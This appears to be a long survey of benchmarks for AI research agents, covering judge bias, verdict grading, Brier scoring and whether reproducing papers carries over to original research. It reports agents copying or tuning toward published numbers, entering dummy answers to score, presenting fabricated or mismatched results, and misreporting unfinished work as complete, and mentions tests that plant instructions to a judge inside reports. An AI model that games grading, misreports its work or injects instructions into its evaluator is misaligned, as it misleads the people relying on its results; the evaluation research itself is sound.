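*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives a more optimistic view, based on exams. With a good rubric, small, cheap judges gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Almost all of the rubric's benefit came from including the official answer.

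Reproduction tests have an official answer too, the published number, and comparing a result with it is the easy part of the judge's job. The judge also has to decide whether the agent ran the right experiment and whether its departures from the paper matter. The judge cannot answer those questions by checking the published number, so the exam result probably does not apply to them.

### A judge related to the agent

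Some models recognise and favour their own writing, which is a concern when the judge and an agent come from the same developer. RECLAIM avoided this problem because its judge came from Anthropic and none of its four agents did. In PaperBenchX, GPT-5.6-sol graded all ten agents, including itself and GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. GPT-6 Astra finished only 0.91 points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, so a slight bias could have decided first place.

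The evidence that judges favor their own models when grading research is weak so far. PaperBench's o3-mini judge gave its lowest average score to o3-mini itself and its highest to a Claude model. In Replica, the GPT-5.5 judge scored Claude Opus 4.8 slightly above GPT-5.5 on average. These results rule out an overwhelming preference, but a judge could still have scored its own model a few points too high.

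Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for the bias directly and could not settle the question:

| Developer of the agents | Criteria failed by GPT-6 Astra | Criteria failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents in percentage points, as one would expect if it favoured them, but most lenient towards OpenAI's in relative terms. It cut the failures of OpenAI's agents by almost two thirds and those of Anthropic's by about half. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

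Training an agent on a judge's scores creates a bigger risk. If the judge wrongly rewards something, the agent will learn to do more of it, and the same judge will score that as an improvement. Hughes and colleagues trained Faraday this way, an agent that also uses GPT-5.5 in Codex to write its code. They hid the rubric from Faraday and had people compare its attempts with those of other agents. In the attempts chosen for comparison, the judge had scored Faraday higher, and people did too. This supports the judge's scores in Faraday's favour, but it cannot reveal cases where people would rate Faraday higher and the judge would not.

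### When a program can do the checking

A program can check some criteria without a judge, such as whether a file exists, the units are right, the code runs on a clean machine and the new number is within the tolerance. In PaperBenchX, Wu and colleagues use such checks wherever they can and leave only criteria that need scientific interpretation to the model. They also tested the grading by tampering with submissions. In some, they corrupted a single input and confirmed that only the criteria depending on it lost credit. In others, they planted instructions to the judge in a report or log to see whether the text could change the rubric or override a check.

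A PaperBench score depends partly on whether anyone runs the code. In a cheaper version, Code-Dev, nobody runs the code and the judge only reads it. With the same scaffold, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the Code-Dev score explains less than a quarter of the variation in the full score.

Grading programs also make mistakes, as the errors in CORE-Bench showed. A program will apply a bad rule consistently, but anyone can inspect the rule, fix it and grade every attempt again with almost no extra work.

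Checking where a number came from is harder than checking its value. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the obvious method, searching the agent's files for the reported number, accepts 87% to 95% of numbers that do not belong to the result the paper describes. An agent's files contain thousands of numbers, and the same value often appears in several places. In one paper, a reported result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting.

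They built a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then repeats the search with ten nearby false values, such as 0.4581 or 0.4585 for 0.4583. It certifies the number only if the labels match well enough and the true value matches better than all the false ones. For example, it certified an entropy of 0.8749 bits because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits".

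They compared the program with a model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 211 numbers that people had labelled. Of these, 158 came from the right experiment and 53 did not:

| | Correct numbers accepted | Wrong numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 78 of 158 (49%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |
| Model judge | about 95% | 19 of 53 (36%) |

The program misses half of the correct numbers, so a number it does not certify may well be right. The model accepts nearly all of the correct numbers but also more than a third of the wrong ones. Of the 129 numbers not used to tune the methods, 52 passed both checks, and people agreed with 51 of those. An organiser could accept numbers that pass both checks and have people review the rest, which would still be about 60% of the numbers. The checks establish only where a number came from. A number can come from the run the agent describes and still be wrong if the experiment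 was flawed.

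## Should an agent earn credit for finding that a paper is wrong?

If a test gives credit only for matching the published number, an agent that runs the experiment properly and finds the number wrong gets no credit, while one that keeps adjusting the experiment until it gets that number receives full credit. Suppose the published number is wrong, but each new random seed or setting has an independent 5% chance of producing a result within the test's tolerance. An agent that tries 20 of them will find at least one match 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

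Agents can also skip the tuning and report the number from the paper. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the data and code behind 54 papers and set them 221 tasks. In ten of the tasks, some of the data or code was missing, and the correct answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents gave that answer every time when they had only the data and code. When they also had the paper, Claude Code was right on only 63% of these tasks and Codex on 90%, because the agents tended to report the paper's number instead.

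In a further test, the agents had the paper and a prompt to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones. Claude Code was right on 70% of the impossible tasks and Codex on 60%. Each figure comes from ten tasks run three times, so the difference between 63% and 70% means little. The paper alone seems to have misled Claude Code, while Codex also responded to the prompt. Yet with the paper and the prompt, Codex's accuracy over all 221 tasks rose from 62% to 74%, largely because it gave up less often, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would have counted the prompt as an improvement.

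Organisers can remove the results from a paper before giving it to the agent, so that the agent has no number to copy or tune towards. But the agent still earns nothing for an honest result that contradicts the paper. To reward such a result, a test has to grade the agent's conclusion about whether the claim can be reproduced.

### Verdicts on 112 social science papers

Grading agents on their verdicts about whether claims are sound can reverse their ranking. In the earlier example with 74 sound claims in 100, a careless agent that forced matches on some unsound claims scored 80% and a careful one scored 67%. Under verdict grading, the careful agent also gets credit for rejecting all 26 unsound claims and scores 93%. The careless agent loses credit for the 13 matches it forced but gains credit for the 13 unsound claims it failed to match, so it stays at 80%.

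This kind of grading needs papers whose status people have already established. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *REPRO-Bench*, collected 112 social science papers with public reports by people who had checked them. Most came from the Institute for Replication's large project. To get enough bad papers, they added others with known errors, including seven that journals had retracted. The agent receives the paper, its data and code, and a list of the main findings. It then has to give the same score that the human report implies:

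| Score | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The major findings are irreproducible | 20 |
| 2 | The code has minor errors or inconsistencies | 36 |
| 3 | The paper has minor reporting problems, such as rounding errors | 8 |
| 4 | The major findings are fully reproducible | 48 |

An agent that answered 4 every time, without opening a file, would be right on 48 of the 112 papers, or 42.9%. Only one of the five published systems did better:

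| System | Gave a valid score | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 20% | 10.7% |
| AutoGPT | 61% | 20.5% |
| CORE-Agent | 46% | 21.4% |
| REPRO-Agent | 93% | 36.6% |
| Always answering 4 | 100% | 42.9% |
| PaperRepro | 100% | 44.6% |

The agents did not know how common each score was, so they could not have planned to answer 4 every time. The comparison still shows that their verdicts contained little information. The system in *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which combines several specialised agents, was right on only two more papers than always answering 4 would have been.

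The other systems scored low partly because some of their answers were missing. CORE-Agent gave a valid score for 52 papers and was right on 24 of them, or 46%. Hu and colleagues built REPRO-Agent by adding instructions to CORE-Agent. One instruction was to enter a dummy score before starting work, which could still count if the agent later got stuck. This can raise accuracy without improving the agent's judgement, and Hu and colleagues did not measure its effect separately.

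PaperRepro's errors matter more than its average. It gave a score of 1 to 17 of the 20 irreproducible papers, but also to 32 of the other 92, so about two thirds of its 49 findings of irreproducibility were wrong. Judged only on whether the major findings reproduce, PaperRepro would be right on 69% of the papers, while an agent that never gave a 1 would be right on 82%.

Zhang and colleagues traced the causes of these 32 false accusations. In 14 cases, PaperRepro failed to set up the software, and in another 7 it chose the wrong script or ran scripts in the wrong order. It had treated its own failure as the paper's. Hu and colleagues found the same error in the older systems, which sometimes concluded that data were missing when the files were in another folder. A verdict test therefore needs a separate answer for "I could not run this".

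All of these results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current agents should make far fewer setup errors. Claude Code, for example, completed every task that Alizadeh and colleagues gave it. Recognising a subtle error in code that runs is a different skill, and PaperRepro gave the correct score to only 14% of the papers whose true score was 2.

Some of the human labels were also wrong. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the benchmark and corrected 13 of its 112 entries. Some of these labels contradicted the human reports, and others reflected problems outside the findings on the agent's list. On the corrected version, PaperRepro scored 50.9% and the constant answer scored 45.5%. PaperRepro's lead over the constant answer was smaller than 13 entries in both versions, so organisers should have a second person check the labels before using them to rank agents.

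### Verdicts on replications

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) requires verdicts on the replication of 39 studies that SCORE had repeated with new data. The result was again significant with the same pattern in 20 of them, and in 19 it was not. Always answering that the study replicated would therefore be right 51.3% of the time.

The agent works through three stages. In the extraction stage, it reads the paper, records details of the claim and method, and searches the web for new data that could test the claim. In the generation stage, it writes a plan before running the analysis. In the interpretation stage, it compares the output with the original result and decides whether the claim replicated. Nguyen and colleagues supply the human team's data for the analysis, so an agent can continue even if its search fails.

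| Model | Found at least one of the needed data sources | Score for running the analysis | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 95 | 77% |
| o3 | 58% | 95 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 80 | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58% | 69 | 49% |

The models did worst at finding data. The search step applied to 19 studies, and no model found every source it needed for more than three of them. The models did best at running the analysis, but doing it well did not guarantee a correct verdict. GPT-5 and o3 had almost identical execution scores, yet GPT-5 got four more verdicts right. With 39 studies, GPT-5's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%.

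The main results also come from an easier task than replication. The agents had the human team's new data and its code, which they translated into Python where necessary. They were in effect reproducing the human replication, and a perfect agent could have got nearly every verdict right. When GPT-5 had the data but not the code, its verdicts agreed less often with the human ones.

Only 39 of ReplicatorBench's 3,128 graded checkpoints are final verdicts. A single average over all the checkpoints would barely change if an agent got every verdict wrong, so Nguyen and colleagues are right to report the verdicts separately. But they count an inconclusive answer as wrong, so an agent that reports that its code failed scores no better than one that wrongly reports that the paper is wrong, and worse than one that guesses correctly.

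### A scoring rule that rewards honest doubt

Organisers can avoid this by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the agent's probability and the truth:

Brier score = average of (f − y)²

Here f is the probability the agent gives that the claim is reproducible, and y is 1 if it is reproducible and 0 if not. A lower score is better. An agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25, whether or not the claim is reproducible.

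Suppose a test has 100 claims and half are false. One agent always answers "reproduced" with complete certainty. A second agent uses the evidence it found to estimate the probability that each claim is true. It gives 40 claims a 90% chance, and 36 of them are true. It gives another 40 a 10% chance, and 4 are true. It can't decide about the last 20, so it gives them 50%, and 10 are true. Its probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often the claims are true. A third agent has the same evidence but rounds every probability to 0% or 100%, guessing on the last 20.

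| Agent | Raw accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reproduced", with certainty | 50% | 0.50 |
| Always 50%, with a coin toss for the verdict | 50% | 0.25 |
| Calibrated probabilities | 82% | 0.122 |
| The same evidence, always with certainty | 82% | 0.18 |

Raw accuracy gives the last two agents the same score, although a user could trust the calibrated one to indicate which verdicts need checking. It also gives the same score to the agent that admits ignorance and the one that approves everything. The Brier score distinguishes the agents in both pairs.

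An agent cannot improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating. If the evidence supports a probability c and the agent reports f, its expected score is

c(1 − f)² + (1 − c)f² = c(1 − c) + (f − c)²

This is lowest when f = c. By contrast, the ICML challenge gave equal points for verified and falsified claims and none for inconclusive ones, so a participant who was only 55% sure of a verdict could expect more points from declaring it than from reporting an inconclusive result.

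The mix of claims still affects the score. If 82% of claims are reproducible, as in REPRO-Bench when scores 2 to 4 count as reproducible, an agent that gives every claim an 82% probability of being reproducible gets a Brier score of about 0.15 without examining anything. Evaluators should therefore publish the score of the best constant answer next to the agent's.

### How far a verdict can get without running anything

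Giving the same answer for every paper is the lowest reasonable baseline. People can do better just by reading each paper, and an agent that runs the analysis ought to do better than those readers.

SCORE tested two ways of collecting human forecasts for about 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim and the organisers combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. With either method, a claim that replicated had about a 76% chance of having a higher forecast than one that did not.

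GPT-5 scored 77% on ReplicatorBench, barely higher than the forecasters, even though it had the data that decided the outcome and they had to predict it. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies differ and both are small, but it suggests that a 2025 agent's replication verdicts contained little more information than an informed reader's guess.

Machines have been worse at forecasting replication. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues built three systems for SCORE, but none could distinguish the claims that replicated from those that did not (*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, 2026). The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition with three rounds. In the first, none of the 10 teams beat the score of 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. In the second, after teams had seen the earlier outcomes, all 15 beat that score. *Predicting Replicability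 Challenge* reports median accuracy of 51% in the first round and 63% in the second.

The third round used 41 claims about health behaviour, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The models could still rank claims, as 61% of those in the top fifth of the forecasts replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But the highest forecasts were much too confident. The replication rate dropped from 55% to 46% between rounds, and the Center for Open Science suspects that the teams anchored on the older rate. An agent that learns its probabilities from one set of papers can fail in the same way on the next set.

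The center believes automated forecasts need a Brier score consistently below 0.20 to be useful for evaluating research. Even established methods have not clearly reached that threshold. On 70 replicated studies, *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) found a score of 0.220 for prediction markets and 0.216 for predictive power, a statistical measure that takes very little effort to calculate.

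These scores are a better baseline than a coin toss for testing replication verdicts. If an agent scores 0.22 after hours of computing, its experiments may have added nothing beyond what a simple formula could provide. Evaluators can check by asking the agent for one probability after it reads the paper and another after it runs the analysis, then measuring how much the score improves. Replications should improve it a lot, since Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* that they are much more informative about a finding than forecasts are.

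### Why a discrepancy is not a failed claim

Agents also find problems that nobody asked about, and tests could pay for those too. The difficulty is that nearly every paper contains some.

The workflow by Schwartz and colleagues flagged discrepancies in more than three quarters of the articles it examined from five leading economics journals, counting their appendices. They treat reproduction partly as a check on whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, so some discrepancies may be its own errors. They are still revising the workflow as they learn from individual cases. The Institute for Replication's human teams reproduced 85% of the results in a smaller set of recent papers, so most of the flags probably do not mean that a headline result failed.

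*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an article from The Economist about another audit, in which the company Refine used several AI models to review 100 randomly chosen papers from the leading economics journals. A person then checked the results for serious errors. The review flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

The human reports behind REPRO-Bench describe errors that range from harmless to serious. One paper mistakenly rounded 3.848 to 3.85 and then to 3.9, which did not affect its argument. Another coded missing values for gender inconsistently, but its main findings survived. In a study of housing discrimination, the code gave the same value for colour to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other", and correcting this changed the main findings significantly. An auditor that counted discrepancies would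 record one for each paper, even though their effects were so different.

A result can also be fragile even when the code reproduces the published number exactly. Schwartz and colleagues found that removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100% in 963 of the 1,908 articles they tested this way. An agent that reports such fragility has learned something useful about the claim, but it would earn no credit on a test that scores only mismatches.

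In machine learning, many discrepancies are gaps in the evidence. Iversen and colleagues used their system, AuditOwl, to find 609 discrepancies in NeurIPS papers, and most were incomplete code or mismatches between the paper and the code. AuditOwl rated 388 of the 609 medium or high in severity. It found code for every traced result in only 8% of papers. Missing code prevents an outsider from checking a result, but the result may still be correct.

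The researchers who checked AuditOwl's precision judged two of 120 findings incorrect, but with a sample of that size the true error rate could be as high as 6%. About half of AuditOwl's findings come with a check that a reviewer can run, which makes them much easier to confirm than a written opinion.

Measuring recall, the share of real errors that an auditor finds, requires a separate test with known errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report that the best models' recall on policy evaluation papers rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The 99% comes from the part of the test with single errors, and they measured precision with an older model, so we can't tell from this test how many false alarms the best model raises. Errors in theory may be harder to find. The article that Cowen quotes describes an experiment by the economist Alexis Akira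 Toda, who found that AI makes a suspected flaw easier to check but cannot yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to locate it.

Running the code seems to reduce false alarms. *Beyond the Text* (2026) compared an auditor that only read papers and code with one that also ran experiments. The read-only auditor caught many inconsistencies but raised so many false alarms that its F1 score was low. The auditor that ran the code had a better balance between catching inconsistencies and avoiding false alarms.

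A test could therefore give a little credit for a discrepancy that a reviewer confirms, and much more if the agent corrects the problem, reruns the analysis and shows that the claim no longer holds. It also needs a penalty for false accusations, or agents will flag everything. Suppose a confirmed finding earns 1 point and a false one costs m points. Reporting a suspicion then pays only if the chance that it is right exceeds

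m / (1 + m)

With a penalty of 1 point, an agent should report anything it considers more likely than not. With a penalty of 9, it should be at least 90% sure. Reviewers judged 90% of the sampled AuditOwl findings to be both correct and more than trivial, so as a group these would break even at a penalty of 9. PaperRepro's verdicts that a paper was irreproducible were right 17 times in 49 and would lose points at any penalty above about 0.5. Pointing to a line of code that differs from the paper is much easier than establishing that the paper's major findings are irreproducible, so an agent's success at the first task is not enough reason to trust it with the second.

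## Does success at reproduction carry over to original research?

Developers use reproduction scores to watch for AI systems that could do research without people. This assumes that an agent that reproduces papers well can also produce good new ones. Hardly anyone has tested the assumption directly, but several projects in 2026 gave agents new problems. Their results suggest that skill at building and running experiments carries over. Agents struggle more with deciding which idea to pursue, when to abandon it and what the results mean, and reproducing a paper tests these abilities much less.

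### The case for transfer and the case against it

Hughes argues that skill at reproduction carries over to original research because papers leave gaps that the agent has to fill. If a paper doesn't give the learning rate, the agent has to guess one, test it and work out whether a bad result comes from the guess or from a bug. If the original experiment took a week and the agent has an hour, the agent also has to decide which parts of the experiment matter to the claim. Many human researchers start their careers by reproducing papers.

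Hughes's company, Inherent, gives an example in its announcement of the work. In 1821, Michael Faraday invented the electric motor while repeating other people's experiments for a review of electromagnetism. This shows that the same skills can serve both reproduction and discovery, but one case can't show how often reproduction leads to discovery.

Success at reproduction may not carry over to original research, because a published paper gives the agent a question, a method and the knowledge that someone obtained an answer. An agent that measures an accuracy of 60% where the paper reports 79.42% has good reason to keep looking for a mistake in its work. In original research, 60% might be the correct result, and the researcher has to decide whether the idea or the test was flawed without a published number for comparison.

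A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a project succeeds only if the researcher picks a worthwhile idea, with probability c, and then tests it properly, with probability e:

chance of success = c × e

Reproduction mainly measures e. If c is 10%, raising e from 50% to 90% raises the chance of success at original research from 5% to 9%. An agent must be able to run experiments to succeed at research, but it may still fail most of the time even if it runs them almost perfectly.

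### Research questions without a published answer

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to extend papers instead of reproducing them. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own work and set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and the proposed direction, and must write a new paper and submit it with the supporting code and logs.

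About half of the 15 directions are exploratory. In one, the agent has to decide which experiment would show how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. Nine agents attempted every direction, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work.

None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. The model judge found that 114 failed on integrity, most often because the paper didn't match its code or reported numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity check and contained everything required.

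The zero makes the best agents look worse than they were. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the conditions on deliverables and scientific results. An agent with an independent 84% chance of meeting each of 20 such conditions would meet all of them only 3% of the time. Some conditions concern record-keeping, such as writing a timestamped plan before the evaluation, and 128 submissions had inadequate files or records. But 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets. No human researchers have carried out these follow-ups yet, so there is no human result to compare with the agents' work.

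Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions to find out what went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was finished or correct. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of kernel (a mathematical function) at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one setting. It built its completion checker from the same script, so the checker reported all 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. In 34 submissions, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall without fixing it.

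Agents made similar mistakes in RECLAIM, where they often left rebuilt methods unchecked and stopped with most of their computing allowance unused. This is some of the best evidence for a link between reproduction and original research. An agent that doesn't check its work properly will do badly at both, and a reproduction test can reveal the problem more easily because the agent's result can be compared with a known one.

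In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent, Claude Opus 4.8, only a research question. They took two questions from unpublished conference submissions and had one of each paper's authors review the agent's answer. One question concerned the structure of the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables has relied on. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits for each question and additional money for computing.

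Both reviewers rejected the results, giving the persona paper a 2 and the table paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They criticised poorly justified data and experiments, a lack of new contributions and nearly unreadable writing. In the table paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The paper's reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

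Both reviewers said the agent's initial ideas resembled the reviewers' own first approaches, but the agent discarded them too early, after tests on small or artificial datasets. In the persona project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Its own automated reviews never recommended acceptance, but it responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both projects ended with more than half of the model credits unspent.

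The engineering went much better. The agent debugged its machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. A grader who looked only at the engineering would have given the agent a high mark.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex tool and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures were probably not specific to the first model or its software. Both models are now several months old, so the results are weaker evidence about the newest ones.

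### Checking the papers that agents write

The integrity failures raise the question of whether others could reproduce an agent's own research. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) used a coding agent to check 6,978 results and figures in 144 AI-written papers against the papers' code. The agent read the code first and ran it where reading wasn't enough. It verified 50.0% of the claims and could not check 28.8%. In the remaining 21.2%, the paper contradicted its data, code or results.

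Chen and colleagues call these contradictions fabrications, but the category includes bugs and careless descriptions as well as made-up numbers. The most common type, at 16.8% of all claims, was an experiment that differed from the one described in the paper. In nearly half of those cases, the code used simulated or fixed values instead of running part of the experiment.

| Source of the papers | Papers | Claims verified | Claims that could not be checked | Claims contradicted | Papers with at least one contradiction |
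|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50% |
| Agents4Science conference, accepted (2025) | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59% |
| Agents4Science conference, rejected (2025) | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10% |

The average of 21.2% therefore describes none of the sources well. AI Scientist, the oldest system, did better than MLR-Agent, perhaps because it only had to edit working code. The accepted conference papers had few contradictions mainly because the checker could not test most of their claims.

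Six researchers reviewed the 144 contradictions the checker found in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142. They did not look for ones it had missed, so the true rate could be higher. AI reviewers that judged the conference papers mostly from the text had missed more than 85% of the contradictions.

Newer agents may be more prone to mixing up real results than to inventing them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 *Into the Unknown* submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. The benchmark's judge found fixed values presented as computed results in only 2 of the 135 submissions. Mixed-up results are easier to correct than invented ones, but they mislead readers just as much.

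Reproduction tests partly measure how well an agent keeps records. RECLAIM's judge traces each reported number back to a run, so an agent that keeps poor records loses marks. But the agent has only one target to report, whereas a full paper may have dozens of numbers from many experiments.

### A community of 936 agents

In the largest experiment so far, agents were good at checking one another's work but produced few new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the study, which was led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms. They wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. Humans chose topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

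When agents recomputed headline findings from saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. They were much less reliable when they read only the text. Referees without access to the code caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When a guest editor turned criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion.

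Interpreting results was another weakness. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. The agent in the table project had made the same error. Reproduction seldom exposes this error, because the agent can use the published result as a guide to what to look for.

The study compared 125 of the agents' papers with 166 human papers, all on continual learning (how models can keep learning without forgetting). It found that 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents'. A proposed fix beat the strongest existing method in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents'.

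That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences and the agents' papers had not been selected in this way. In a fairer comparison, with 202 human preprints, the human papers scored only 0.39 points out of 10 higher on novelty. The agents' papers scored about 2 points higher on experimental rigour, although their overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured replication process. Two Gemini models gave these ratings from the text alone, and such judges can fail to distinguish a real paper from scrambled words, according to the same study. The size of the novelty gap is therefore uncertain, although the human papers scored higher in both comparisons.

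### New methods where a program keeps score

Agents have done much better at original work when they can measure their progress. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the code released with published computer science papers and deletes the part that contains each paper's contribution. The agent has five hours to write a replacement that beats the original. It can submit unlimited versions and gets a score for each, but it cannot see the original or the final tests.

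An agent passes a task only if its final version meets the threshold on every metric and every test case. For one video-generation method, the replacement has to take at most 96% of the original's running time while keeping image quality within set limits. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of 48 tasks (58%), the best result among the 12 agents in the paper. On 16 of the tasks, no agent passed. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later leaderboard of 20 models, on which two Gemini 4 models passed 26 tasks each and GPT-6 Astra passed 22.

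At least one of the replacements contained a clever idea. The task was to let someone look up a database entry without the server learning which one. In the original method, each reply includes a check value for every group of entries. The user needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal their previous lookup. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all the values with two checksums, a technique some disk arrays use to recover from two failed disks. The user can recover the value they need from the checksums, and each lookup became 27% smaller.

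Mang and colleagues discovered this only by reading the code. Another agent got a slightly higher score with a much smaller saving, so the researchers could not have identified the better idea from the pass rate or the score. To measure originality, an evaluator has to look at how an agent improved a result as well as by how much.

*FrontierCS 2* also suggests that an agent need not master reproduction before it can do anything new. GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced only 14% of the tasks in PaperBenchX but beat the authors' code on 46% of those in *FrontierCS 2*. The tests cover different papers, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, original work can be easier than reproduction, because PaperBenchX requires the agent to follow someone else's procedure closely, while *FrontierCS 2* lets it choose any approach and scores each attempt.

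Other tests with automatic scoring show the same strength. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the model beat experts' programs on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks when it had up to 12 hours to improve working code. In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof line by line, so an agent can contribute a new theorem even if it would be unreliable at running or describing experiments.

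In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026), agents rebuilt the methods of 1,000 AI papers without human help and turned each into a problem for other agents. On ten of these problems, agents that started from the rebuilt method improved on it in 84% of attempts. Agents that saw only the problem and had to invent a method beat the paper's method in 74% of attempts.

These rates are higher than in *FrontierCS 2*, but the standard for success is lower. The agents had to beat a rebuilt version of the method, often on a smaller experiment, and the original full version might be stronger. Success is also judged on a weighted average of scores, and half of that average comes from tests the agent could see while it worked.

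Automatic scoring does not always lead to a good new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen the technique, and their best efforts achieved 15% of its improvement despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents also launched many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. Correcting for this selection left little of the claimed improvement.

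| Test | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Into the Unknown* | A paper, its code and data, and a new direction | Every condition set by the scientist | 0 of 15 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | A paper that its expert reviewer would accept | Both rejected |
| Owen and Bye | A training problem that people had recently made progress on | The gain from the human method | 15% of that gain |
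| *FrontierCS 2* | Working code with the key part deleted | Better than the authors' code on every measure | 28 of 48 |
| Lu and colleagues | A problem and a way to score solutions | Better on average than a rebuilt version of the paper's method | 74% of all agents' attempts |

The two tests with the highest success rates give the agent a narrow problem and frequent feedback. A reproduction target provides some feedback, but less than those tests do. The agent knows the number it should reach, but if it gets a different one, it can't tell from the mismatch alone which of its many choices was wrong.

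### Training an agent to reproduce papers

If reproduction and original research draw on the same skills, training an agent on one should make it better at the other. Faraday comes closest to testing this. Hughes started with Qwen3.6-27B, one of the weaker agents in RECLAIM, and trained it on 242 of Replica's figure-reproduction tasks, all from machine learning papers, with the original figures hidden and the judge's marks as the reward.

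Faraday uses GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. Before training, Faraday with this tool was the weakest agent in the comparison. After training, it scored higher than both GPT-5.5 working alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine learning tasks. The coding tool was the same throughout, so Faraday had become better at deciding what the tool should do. Hughes also rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt 24 times to try to get the same gain, but this made little difference.

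Some of what Faraday learned would be useful in any research. In one task, a neural network had to learn a rhythm, but training failed. The coding tool then tried to set the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training procedure that worked. Setting the values by hand is the kind of shortcut that Chen and colleagues often found in AI-written papers.

The 73% comes from tasks that Faraday had trained on. On 68 new tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, it beat both Claude and GPT-5.5 on 60%, and its average score was 6% and 8% higher than theirs, respectively. The training therefore carried over to new fields, but all of these tasks were still reproductions.

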